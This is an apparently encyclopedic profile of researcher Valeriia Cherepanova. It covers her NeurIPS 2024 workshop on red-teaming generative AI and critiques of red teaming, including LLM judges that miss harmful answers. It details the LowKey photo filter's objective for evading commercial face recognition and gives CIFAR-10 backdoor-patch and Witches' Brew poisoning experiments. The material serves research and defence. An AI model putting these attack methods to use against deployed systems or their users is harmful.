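# Valeriia Cherepanova on adversarial robustness and red-teaming generative AI

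## Cherepanova's career and public statements on red teaming

Valeriia Cherepanova is a machine learning researcher who studies how AI systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. Cherepanova received a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2023 and then joined the Responsible AI group at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The earlier papers are mostly about face recognition, tampered training data and bias, while the later ones are mostly about data in tables and the language models behind chatbots. In December 2024, Cherepanova was one of eight organisers of a workshop on red teaming generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Almost all of Cherepanova's research is joint. The entry *Valeriia Cherepanova* in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists only one work without co-authors, the doctoral thesis.

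### Basic terms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model go wrong while the input looks much the same to a person. For example, changing the colours in a photo of a dog too slightly for anyone to notice could make a phone's photo app label the dog as a cat.

Finding such a change is much like training a model, but with the opposite goal. Cherepanova (2023) explains in *Adversarial Robustness and Fairness in Deep Learning* that training adjusts a network's weights (the internal numbers θ that determine its behaviour) to make a loss L(f_θ(x), y) as small as possible on average. The loss measures how far the network's answer for an input x is from the correct label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change δ to the input that makes L(f_θ(x + δ), y) large. Both searches use gradients, which give the rate at which the loss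 rises or falls as each number changes.

Data poisoning, which happens earlier in a model's lifecycle, means altering data that the model will learn from or refer to so that it later makes errors. For example, a spammer can poison a filter that learns from users' clicks by opening a few hundred mail accounts and marking junk as "not spam" in all of them.

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. White-box access exposes a model's weights and gradients, while black-box access, which customers of a commercial service usually get, gives only its outputs. An attacker without gradients can send the system many queries, or can compute an attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Whether an attack transfers has to be tested. A defence that stops attackers who are unaware of it may do nothing against adaptive attackers, who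 know the method in use and adjust to it.

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws before they cause harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers followed. Governments then wrote it into policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to disclose their adversarial testing.

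### Career and thesis

Cherepanova earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow (2013 to 2017), then a master's in modelling biological complexity from University College London. In August 2018 Cherepanova started a PhD in applied mathematics at Maryland under the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, and defended it on 27 July 2023.

Cherepanova did two summer internships at Amazon during the doctorate, neither of which had much to do with adversarial attacks. In 2021, according to Cherepanova's curriculum vitae, the intern project was a model to detect privacy policies that broke the rules among third-party "skills", the add-on apps for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The model went into production. In 2022, Cherepanova worked on voice search for Fire TV, building models to sort Alexa's mistakes into types and to predict which searches would be popular.

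The thesis brings together four joint studies under two headings, adversarial attacks and unfairness. In the introduction, Cherepanova describes attackers as "malicious actors" who manipulate inputs to deceive a model, but the attacker in the first study is an ordinary social media user. This user alters photos with a tool, LowKey, so that face recognition systems cannot match them to new pictures of the same person. The second study presents a defence against poisoned training data. The third examines the effects of face data with unequal numbers of men and women, or unequal numbers of photos of each, and the fourth tests methods for making neural networks fairer.

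Cherepanova has said she studied both attacks and unfairness in her thesis because neural networks were going into healthcare, self-driving cars and finance, where errors have serious consequences whether or not anyone intended them. This is a broader view of what counts as a flaw than the one in traditional computer security, and the 2024 workshop started from a similarly broad view.

Cherepanova joined AWS Responsible AI in Seattle as a postdoctoral scientist in September 2023. The work there includes "Talking Nonsense", a 2024 paper with James Zou on how language models respond to gibberish. Cherepanova's homepage still listed the same position in January 2026, but its newest news item was from January 2024, so the listing may well be out of date.

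### The NeurIPS 2024 workshop

Cherepanova co-organised "Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries?", held on 15 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Red Teaming GenAI* programme lists her first among the organisers, followed by Bo Li, Niv Cohen, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, Avital Shafran, Nil-Jana Akpinar and James Zou. It doesn't identify a lead organiser, and the order of names doesn't show who did what. Cherepanova has written papers with Cohen, Akpinar and Zou, and with two of the invited speakers, Jonas Geiping and Gowthami Somepalli.

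The organisers asked for papers of four to nine pages. Their call described red teaming as the use of adversarial tactics to identify flaws in generative AI systems, such as security vulnerabilities, harmful or discriminatory outputs, privacy breaches and copyright violations. They also listed researchers' existing responses, including defending models against attack, erasing unwanted concepts from them, and "leveraging adversaries for beneficial purposes", a fair description of LowKey.

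The day's program was varied, with seven invited talks, six contributed talks, a panel and thirty-eight posters. Danqi Chen spoke about simple failures in generative models and how to fix them, Niloofar Mireshghallah about a false sense of privacy, and Geiping under the title "When do adversarial attacks against language models matter?" There were posters on copyright (*CopyBench*), gender bias (*Decoding Biases*), medical applications (*MedAIScout*) and tests that switch between languages (*Code-Switching Red-Teaming*). The program also included some work by people who red-team real products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* had twenty presenters, and Rawat and colleagues (2024) complained in *Attack Atlas* that practitioners get little guidance suited to their needs, despite the academic interest in the subject.

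One contributed talk, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Rylan Schaeffer and fifteen colleagues, reported a negative result. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a vision-language model takes pictures as well as text.) To their credit, the organisers gave it the same ten minutes as the talks on successful attacks. When researchers publish only the attacks that work, nobody can tell how often attacks fail.

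The last invited talk was Max Kaufmann's, on red teaming AI systems in government. It seems to have been a late addition, because the organisers' tentative schedule did not include it. That schedule had a slot for competition results, but the final programme includes no competition.

### Cherepanova's stated views

Cherepanova has said very little in public about red teaming as a practice, and most of what exists is not in Cherepanova's words alone.

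The fullest statement on red teaming is the call for papers, which the eight organisers issued together. They claim that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, become less useful because developers tailor their models too closely to them. They also claim that evaluations must incorporate the latest safety research, since researchers keep finding new ways to break generative models.

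The reasoning behind the first claim seems to be that a benchmark is useful because every model faces the same questions, but once those questions are public, a developer can train towards them, on purpose or by accident. The score then goes up whether or not the weakness has gone away. The second claim is that last year's test cannot contain an attack invented this year. Both are good reasons to keep people looking for new flaws. But the organisers did not discuss a drawback. If the test keeps changing, this year's score is hard to compare with last year's, which makes it difficult to tell whether models are getting safer.

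Cherepanova writes on the homepage that language models have great capabilities, but that researchers keep identifying new vulnerabilities and failure modes, and "we still do not understand their inner workings". The page lists Cherepanova's research interests as inputs unlike anything in the training data, jailbreaks, the detection of AI-written text, and bias. The new vulnerabilities and the lack of understanding are connected, though Cherepanova does not explain how. If engineers could work out from a model's weights what it would do with a strange input, they could find its flaws by analysis. Since they mostly cannot, they have to look for flaws by trying different inputs. The homepage's sentence about vulnerabilities and inner workings is probably the best short argument for red teaming in anything Cherepanova has published.

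Cherepanova's curriculum vitae lists talks and panels up to the end of 2023, on tabular data, face recognition and fairness, but none on red teaming. At the workshop, NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) featured Roei Schuster, Yaron Singer, Alex Tamkin and Bo Li. NeurIPS has a recording of the closing remarks but does not name the speaker, who could be Cherepanova or any of the other organisers. There seem to be no published interviews with Cherepanova on red teaming. Any claim that Cherepanova has a worked-out position on the subject therefore rests on one paragraph of a homepage and a call for papers shared by eight organisers.

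### Criticism of red teaming

The organisers assumed that red teaming is worth doing. In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined what the term meant in practice. They reviewed six publicly documented exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers. They found that the activities called red teaming had rather little in common.

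Some teams had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more often they were told to find anything "harmful". Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to go for whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months. Most testers had black-box access, a few experts got versions of the model without its safety guardrails, and teams that used one language model to attack another usually needed all of the model's parameters. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model might mean any of these things, which provide very different amounts of evidence.

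Outsiders had little chance of finding out which it was. Testers in only three of the six cases published examples of the bad behaviour they found, and one of the three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. No developer gave the complete cost. Every exercise turned up problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed everything that mattered, or stopping a release may never have been a real option. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own staff have conflicting interests and that outside testers usually lack the power to block anything. Without better reporting, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

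They conclude that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and governments offer it as the answer to every worry about AI. They object to how much weight people put on a vague procedure, but report that in all six cases red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that they could study only what companies had disclosed, so undisclosed practice may have been better. Heidari, one of the co-authors, presented the critique at a different NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning. Another co-author, Zachary Lipton, was listed on one of the contributed talks at Cherepanova's workshop.

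As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions. Before the exercise, a team should state which version of the model it is testing, what threat it is considering and what would count as success. During the exercise, it should record who took part and what resources and access they had. Afterwards, it should report the findings, the cost, the proposed fixes and who is responsible for making them.

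Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that most red teaming of generative AI consists of typing prompts into a finished model, or having software do it, and looking for bad answers. Red teams in the armed forces and in computer security also examine the organisation around the machine, including its routines and habits of thought, because many disasters begin there. The public gets to test AI systems only after companies have built them, and has no say in what they build. Singh and colleagues also point out that "adversarial" sometimes refers to a person with bad intentions and sometimes to any test under unusual conditions.

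The workshop's call hardly addresses the vagueness. Its examples of flaws range from security holes to copyright violations, and a model can reproduce a copyrighted text without an adversary. The organisers did ask for quantitative evaluation, which partly provides the structure that Feffer and colleagues wanted, but they did not ask authors to report the time, money or access behind a result. Some contributions, including Geiping's and *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, addressed related questions that the call had not asked about. Kaufmann's talk on government came closest to Singh and colleagues' point about organisations, and nearly everything else in the programme concerned the models themselves.

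The call's one real argument against standardising red teaming is that benchmarks go stale, because developers will train against any fixed list of attacks. But this disagreement is smaller than it appears, since the question bank mostly specifies what testers should write down and leaves them free to attack however they like. A team could invent new attacks every month and still report its budget, access and criterion for success in the same form each time. The organisers could have made such reporting a condition of submission without losing anything they said they cared about.

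Asking for numbers raises another problem, because a person or a model has to decide which answers count as harmful. In 42 of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, researchers had already combined human testing with AI, often using models to write test cases or spot bad outputs. Mila, the Montreal AI institute, includes the abstract of a later paper, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Moritz Ladenburger, Tim Beyer and colleagues, on *Leo Schwinn*, its profile of a visiting researcher. The paper describes "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers, as the de facto standard for evaluation at scale, including tests of how well a model's safety training holds up under attack. It also finds these judges unreliable for such tests. Researchers usually check judges before relying on them, but the checks do not allow for how much the material changes in red teaming, where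 one judge has to grade answers from many models under attack. A low rate of successful attacks may then mean that the model is robust, or only that the judge missed the harmful answers.

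## Tests of LowKey on commercial face recognition

Face recognition is easier to score than a chatbot's answers, because the system either names the right person or doesn't. In *LowKey* (2021), Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues tested their photo filter of the same name on Microsoft Azure Face and Amazon Rekognition, two commercial services to which they had only black-box access. Cherepanova joined Amazon two years later.

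### How face identification works

Identification means working out who is in a photo. Verification, which is used to unlock phones, only checks whether two photos show the same person. The operator of an identification system starts with gallery images, which are stored photos of people whose names are known, often from passports or social media. A probe image is the new photo to be identified, such as a frame from a surveillance camera.

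The software first finds the face in the photo and aligns it, rotating and scaling it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network called a feature extractor then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, with similar faces getting similar lists. The software compares the probe's list with those of the gallery images and returns the closest ones. Adding a person to the gallery usually requires no training, because the operator only has to run the person's photos through the extractor and store the results.

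Rank-k accuracy is the share of probe images for which the right person is among the k closest gallery images. Rank 1 counts only the top match. Rank 50 also matters because police often want a list of suspects and can check fifty faces by eye, so a filter that moves someone from first place to tenth does not hide them from police.

### How LowKey alters a photo

LowKey alters the gallery images because people can control what they post but not what a surveillance camera records. If the features of someone's posted photos are far from those of their real face, a new photo of them should match other people first.

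Up to scaling, LowKey searches for the altered photo x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x is the original photo, and A finds the face, aligns it and shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels. Each fᵢ is one of n = 4 feature extractors, and G is a slight blur. The two squared distances measure how far the altered photo's features have moved from the original's, without the blur and with it. LPIPS measures visible change, and α sets its weight. LowKey takes 50 small steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that increases the total.

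LowKey uses four extractors to help the attack transfer to other systems. When Cherepanova and colleagues altered photos using a single extractor, that extractor's rank-50 accuracy fell from 96.8% to 0.4%, but the accuracy of a different type of extractor was still 53.0%. With all four in the objective, none of eight test extractors scored above 5.5%. These results are weak evidence about unknown systems, and the commercial services were a better test, because four of the eight extractors were the ones LowKey had used and all eight were trained on the same collection of photos.

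The blur term makes the alteration harder to remove. An operator could blur every photo before extracting features to try to remove any fine pattern. This brought rank-1 accuracy back up to between 13% and 23% on photos made without the blur term, but accuracy stayed at 1% or below on photos made with it.

The LPIPS penalty keeps the search from ruining the picture. It compares photos using the features of a network trained on ordinary images, which is meant to approximate what people notice. The change is still visible, though. According to the paper, LowKey changes the texture of skin and adds spots to it.

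### The 2021 results

Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a standard set of over 100,000 photos of 530 known people, and added a million "distractor" photos to make the search harder. They set aside a tenth of each person's photos as probes and put the rest in the gallery. Then they picked 100 people at random and altered all of their gallery photos. The Azure test left out the distractors, which made the search easier, because Microsoft's service updates its model on the gallery and could take only photos with known names.

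The LowKey team compared its tool with Fawkes, a filter that University of Chicago researchers had released in 2020, and ran Fawkes at its strongest setting. Fawkes is meant to mislead a model that trains on the user's photos, but large recognition systems mostly rely on an extractor trained beforehand. The Chicago researchers had also tested Fawkes on commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images.

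| Photos in the gallery | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, rank 50 | Azure, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Main test, Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Main test, LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Main test, fainter LowKey | not given | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Full-size photos, unaltered | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| Full-size photos, LowKey at its strongest | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

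On the main test, Amazon's fifty best candidates included the right person for only about 2.5% of probes when LowKey was used. Fawkes made almost no difference at rank 50. Saving LowKey's altered photos as JPEGs, which discards some detail, raised Amazon's rank-50 figure only to 3.8%.

According to the paper's abstract, LowKey reduces the accuracy of both services to below 1%, which is true of rank-1 accuracy on the main test. On full-size photos, which are closer to what people post, Amazon still ranked the right person first for 11% of probes and in the top 50 for nearly a third. That test included only ten people with 20 probes each, so 11% is 22 photos. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to the services' own steps for finding, aligning and rescaling faces, which affect large photos more. They advise users to apply LowKey to smaller photos.

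The number of photos also mattered, since every extra photo gives the system another chance of a match. The ten people had about 17 gallery images each, and cutting this to five reduced Amazon's rank-50 accuracy from 32.5% to 11%.

The fainter filter used an α of 0.08 instead of 0.05 to make the photos look better. This raised Amazon's rank-50 accuracy from 2.4% to 17.2%. Evidently, the spots could not be made much less visible without losing a good deal of the protection.

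### The objection that a posted photo cannot change

LowKey got its first wide publicity in May 2021, when its developers presented it at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Will Douglas Heaven covered it for MIT Technology Review, in a report that Afrikan Heroes reposted as *How to Stop AI From Recognizing Your Face in Selfies*. Fawkes could not disrupt systems already trained on someone's unaltered photos, and Emily Wenger, one of its developers, thought LowKey might fix this weakness. Wenger's team had noticed Azure suddenly starting to recognise people in some Fawkes images. They didn't know why, but they released an update that worked again, in what Wenger called a "cat-and-mouse arms race".

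Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that there can be no arms race between people who alter their photos and companies that recognise faces, because only the companies can adapt. Once a company has copied a posted photo, the alteration is fixed, but the company can change its recogniser at any time. The photo therefore has to fool every future recogniser for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which can easily be ten years.

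Because the LowKey and Fawkes filters are public, the operator of a face recognition system can run other people's photos through them and train an extractor to recognise the same person with and without the alteration. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with photos of 265 people from FaceScrub, 150 of whom had photos altered by LowKey, and then tested the extractor on different people. Before the training, the system misidentified users of LowKey and two versions of Fawkes in 55% to 77% of new photos, compared with 8% for people who used no filter. Afterwards, its error rate for filter users was no higher than for anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a 2023 commentary in ICLR Blogposts, puts the error rate after training at 5% to 8%.

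An operator who knows nothing about the filters can wait for a better extractor and run the old photos through it. LowKey still fooled MagFace, an extractor released two months after it, but Fawkes did not. LowKey mostly failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. This version misidentified LowKey users in 16% of new photos. CLIP without the adaptation had an error rate of 29%, though it was also worse at recognising people who used no filter.

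The 16% error rate is about double the adapted CLIP's rate on ordinary photos, so LowKey still had some effect. But it offers little protection to someone who wants to stay hidden, since the system got 84% right. An operator could get this robustness without losing accuracy by using MagFace by default and CLIP only when MagFace was unsure. In the researchers' tests, this kept overall accuracy at least as high as MagFace's.

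The evidence for waiting is weaker than the evidence for retraining. Only one of the two newer extractors defeated LowKey, and the critics had built that one themselves. In a second experiment, on ordinary object recognition, they altered images to fool four models from 2015. This cut the share of images with the right label among the models' top five guesses from 93% to zero. On the same images, a model from late 2015 scored 36% and one from 2020 scored 86%. Attacks seem to become less effective as models improve, even when nobody is trying to resist them.

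The objection applies to LowKey even though LowKey is designed for an operator who does not train on the user's photos. The critics' title refers to data poisoning, but poisoning need not involve training data, and their main experiments use the same setup as LowKey's, with a fixed extractor and a search for the nearest gallery image. Retraining uses other people's photos, and waiting requires no new training by the operator. In both cases the operator just runs the stored gallery through the new extractor. LowKey's objective pushes x′ away from x as measured by four particular extractors, which does not guarantee protection against one that appears later.

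A better filter doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects only new photos and the operator can keep using old ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that even one unaltered photo online could greatly reduce the protection. Most adults have at least one, and a company could rely only on photos posted before these filters existed. For most people, this is probably a bigger problem than CLIP.

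The critics' experiments have limits too. The critics used curated photos of celebrities, with one filter user at a time, and did not test their defences on a commercial service. Other choices favoured LowKey, because they gave it faces already aligned and shrunk to the size at which it worked best, and counted only the top match, although the police might accept a list of fifty possible matches.

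### Concessions and replies

Cherepanova and colleagues had already conceded part of this objection. They wrote that LowKey does not always protect users and "may be circumvented by specially engineered robust systems", and they hoped people would stay cautious about what they post. This concession covers an operator who trains against the filter but not one who waits, since nobody designed CLIP to resist LowKey. The LowKey team does not seem to have published a reply.

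In response to the critics, ICLR Blogposts accepts the experiments and the need for legislation, which the critics consider the only real remedy, but points out that laws are slow and differ between countries. It favors a technical stopgap in the meantime. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, argue that critics are holding these filters to the wrong standard. Someone hiding from a government or a large company has far fewer resources than their opponent and can't expect a guarantee. A filter can still give them more time, make mass searches more expensive and register a protest.

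This is a reasonable defence of a more modest product. A protester who needs to avoid a match this month may benefit from a filter that fails next year. But the critics' main worry was that people would post photos they would otherwise have kept private, and those photos stay in the gallery after the filter stops working. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that users need clear warnings about the risks. Users would have to be told that the protection can expire and that they probably won't know when it has.

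### Photo filters since LowKey

Later research suggests that LowKey was tested better than many of the filters that followed it. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, reviewed thirteen filters from 2021 to 2026, including four from 2025. Researchers typically tested them by shrinking the whole photo, or a rough box around the face, and feeding it to the extractor, whereas real systems align the face first. LowKey included alignment in its objective, and Cherepanova and her colleagues scored it against other photos of the same person, but later researchers largely dropped both practices.

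Tests that skip alignment make filters look much stronger than they are. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photos through a realistic pipeline, the success rate of one standard method fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. Adding alignment to that method's objective, as LowKey had done five years earlier, raised its success rate in the realistic pipeline to 74.6%. In their tests on Amazon Rekognition, two filters that had scored 100% and 72% in the usual laboratory test protected only 18% and 8% of photos.

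Much of the loss came from fine patterns that work only if the software samples the photo at exactly the expected points. When the sampling points shifted by half a pixel of the shrunken image, the standard method lost up to 55.5 percentage points, while a filter with smoother patterns lost at most 3.5. This probably helps explain why the blur in LowKey's objective was a good idea. But the measurements are of filters other than LowKey, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2021 test on the current versions of Rekognition or Azure.

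Lagogiannis and colleagues tested LowKey on three freely available extractors. It did poorly when they compared each altered photo with its own original. Two of the extractors still matched about 97% of the pairs, and the third matched 47%. This is a much harder test for a filter than the one in 2021, because the operator already has the original photo. On pairs of different photos of the same person, LowKey did about as well as the strongest of their new filters. They also found that filters generally protect less when the same filter has altered both photos, so an operator could try running LowKey on the probe.

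The main question was whether people would use such filters. In a study with 630 participants, LowKey was among the least acceptable options, even though standard measures rated its photos as the closest to the originals. The favourite was a black-and-white filter modelled on Instagram's "Moon", which changed the picture most. Participants judged photos of strangers, and they saw versions of the new filters with weaker protection. Still, LowKey's penalty for visible change may not reflect what bothers people, who seem to mind blotchy skin more than an obvious change of style.

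The page for LowKey's web tool, hosted by the University of Maryland, was online in November 2025. According to the page, the tool processes a photo in about 30 seconds and then deletes it, but it is unclear whether it still accepts uploads.

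## Training experiments on poisoned data, bias and tables

The tests of LowKey on Amazon's and Microsoft's services could show that the filter worked, but not exactly why, because companies keep their models and training data private. People who measure bias have the same problem. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found gender or racial bias in many commercial face identification systems. The institute's evaluators suspected that the training data caused the bias, but they could not check.

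Researchers who train their own models can change one factor, such as the share of women in the training photos, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. Three of the four studies in Cherepanova's thesis use this design, as does much of the later work on tables.

The results hold for the models and data tested, which are usually much smaller than those companies use. Real datasets also tend to have several flaws at once.

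### Mixing images to weaken poisoned data

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested data augmentation as an easily applied defence against data poisoning. Augmentation alters training images at random so that a model learns general patterns instead of memorising examples. Many developers already use it to improve accuracy.

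MixUp blends two images, xᵢ and xⱼ, and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The program picks λ at random between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, the result might be a truck with a faint deer over it, labelled 70% truck and 30% deer. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other and splits the label by area, so if a piece of the deer image covers 30% of the truck image, the label is the same.

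The first test used a backdoor, a hidden rule planted through training data that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. Borgnia and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on every training image of one class, say trucks, and checked how often the trained network classified a patched image of something else as a truck. With ordinary training, it always did. CutMix lowered the rate to 36%, but MixUp made no difference. When only 10% of the truck images had patches, the attack worked 57% of the time with ordinary training, 42% with MixUp and 23% with CutMix.

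MixUp makes the patch fainter but doesn't remove it, and the label is still partly "truck", so the patch still helps the network predict the label. CutMix can cover the patch or cut it in two while the label stays mostly "truck", so the network has to learn what trucks look like.

CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%. The abstract presents this as a bonus, but the 85% came from a poisoned network that had learned to rely on the patch and probably misclassified most trucks without one. In the test with fewer patches, accuracy was already 94% with ordinary training, and it was 95% with CutMix.

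The second test used Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that is much harder to spot. The attacker makes faint changes to 1% of the training images, leaves their labels correct, and tries to make the model mislabel one particular image. The attacker chooses the changes so that training on the altered images moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would. An adaptive attacker computes the changes on a model trained with the same defence as the victim's.

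| Training method | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| MixUp, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| MixUp, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with blanked patches | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Differential privacy, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, in this case by blanking out a random patch, and trains on the copy the model handles worst. Differential privacy, the main existing defence, adds noise to each training step to limit the influence of any one example.

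MixUp worked better against this attack than against the backdoor. The attack depends on the model giving wrong answers in a small region around the target image. MixUp makes the model's answers change gradually from one training image to the next, so such a region is harder to create.

The claim of no accuracy loss in the paper's title is true only of the weaker defences. Four-image MixUp and MaxUp, which nearly stopped the basic attack, lowered accuracy by about five and six percentage points. That is still a better tradeoff than differential privacy, which lowered accuracy by ten points and did worse than MaxUp against the adaptive attack.

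Against CutMix, the attacker who knew about the defence oddly did worse than the one who didn't. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that even an informed attacker cannot predict where the cut will fall. They may be right, but an informed attacker can still use the basic attack, so 75% is the safer estimate. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the two differ by only three runs.

The same eight researchers and Furong Huang followed this with *DP-InstaHide* (2021), which combines augmentation with differential privacy to get a provable defence. Later research on poisoning, including *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), cites the original paper, but that does not show that its results were retested. The 2020 figures are for two attacks on one dataset of small images, so they are weak evidence about attacks invented since.

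### Unbalanced face data

To study bias, Cherepanova and colleagues trained face identification models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos labeled male or female. A dataset can contain more men than women, or equal numbers of each but more photos per man. Either imbalance can occur in the training set, the gallery, or both. The researchers varied these separately and measured rank-1 accuracy. The figures below are for ResNet-152, a large image network, trained with CosFace, a common face recognition method.

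| What was unbalanced | Women, balanced data | Women, 80% male data | Men, balanced data | Men, 80% male data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in training set | 89.7% | 88.6% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| People in gallery | 94.7% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| People in both | 91.2% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Photos in training set | 88.8% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Photos in gallery | 92.1% | 85.5% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
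| Photos in both | 84.8% | 48.3% | 91.2% | 92.2% |

The amount of data differed between rows, so the figures are comparable across a row but not down a column.

A model trained on fewer women is worse at telling women apart, but having fewer women in the gallery makes each one easier to find. This is because the models rarely confuse women with men, so nearly all the possible false matches for a woman are other women.

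Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both have the same imbalance, and an auditor who uses that test set can miss most of the harm done by the training data. With 80% men in both sets, the error rate for women was 1.69 times the rate for men, about the same as with balanced data (1.64). But when the researchers tested a model trained on 80% men against a balanced gallery, the ratio was 2.33.

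When the imbalance is in the number of photos per person, its effects in training and testing add up. Extra training photos of a person give the model more to learn from, and extra gallery photos make a match more likely, as they did in the LowKey tests. When 80% of the photos were of men, the test set had about 3.5 photos of each woman and nearly 14 of each man. When the training set also had this imbalance, the model failed to identify women more than half the time, while its accuracy for men hardly changed.

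Part of that drop comes from a common training practice. Training showed the models each person equally often, however many photos there were of that person, so it repeated the same few photos of each woman. Models trained without this practice handled unequal numbers of training photos better.

Models trained on balanced data were still not equally accurate for men and women. For MobileFaceNet, a smaller network, accuracy for women was 88.7% with no women in the training set, 92.4% when women made up a tenth of the people in it, and 94.0% when they made up half, compared with 96.1% for men in the half-and-half case. The gap closed only when about 90% of the people were women. Even untrained networks with random weights did better on men in a balanced gallery, so something about the photos probably makes the men easier to match.

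The percentages would be different for a police database than for celebrity photos, but the reasoning about false matches should still apply as long as the system rarely confuses men with women.

### Fairness penalties that fail on new data

If balanced data isn't enough, developers can build fairness into training. A simple way is to add a penalty for unequal losses, so that training minimises L + α|L_women − L_men|, where α sets the weight of the penalty. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested this and several related methods on faces and chest X-rays, and most of them failed.

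The trouble is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Both losses end up close to zero, so there is hardly any gap left to penalise. An ordinary X-ray model had an average gap between the sexes of 0.002 on training data and 0.047 on test data. (These figures are differences in AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it.)

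Face recognition training pushes different people's features apart by a set margin. The researchers tried a wider margin for women, which should make the model better at telling women apart. On new photos of people from the training set, accuracy for women rose from 82.7% to 86.1%, and the gap between men and women shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. On people the model had never seen, accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7% and the gap grew from 4.2 points to 8.1, so a developer who tested only on people from the training set would have wrongly concluded that the method made the model fairer.

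A penalty that reduces unfairness between some groups can increase it between others. On X-rays, the equal-loss penalty cut the AUC gap between the sexes for consolidation, a lung condition, from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. Most of the reduction in the gap between the sexes came from worse results for men, whose AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.835, while women's rose only from 0.808 to 0.819. The X-ray test set had just 234 images, so these figures are less reliable than those for faces.

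Cherepanova and colleagues got better results on faces with a cruder method. They gave 30% of the men's training photos the names of other men, and accuracy for women rose by 0.8 points while the gap fell from 4.6 points to 3. The researchers had expected wrong labels only to hurt performance. The same method gave inconsistent results on X-rays.

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) tests four ways to make language models' predictions from tables fairer across groups. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the fairness instructions in the prompt.

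### Neural networks and decision trees on tables

Cherepanova's other work on tables, such as patient records with a row for each patient, is mostly about accuracy, especially whether neural networks can beat decision trees, which sort rows by a series of yes-or-no tests. The usual choice for tables is gradient boosting, which adds many small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. CatBoost and XGBoost are popular versions.

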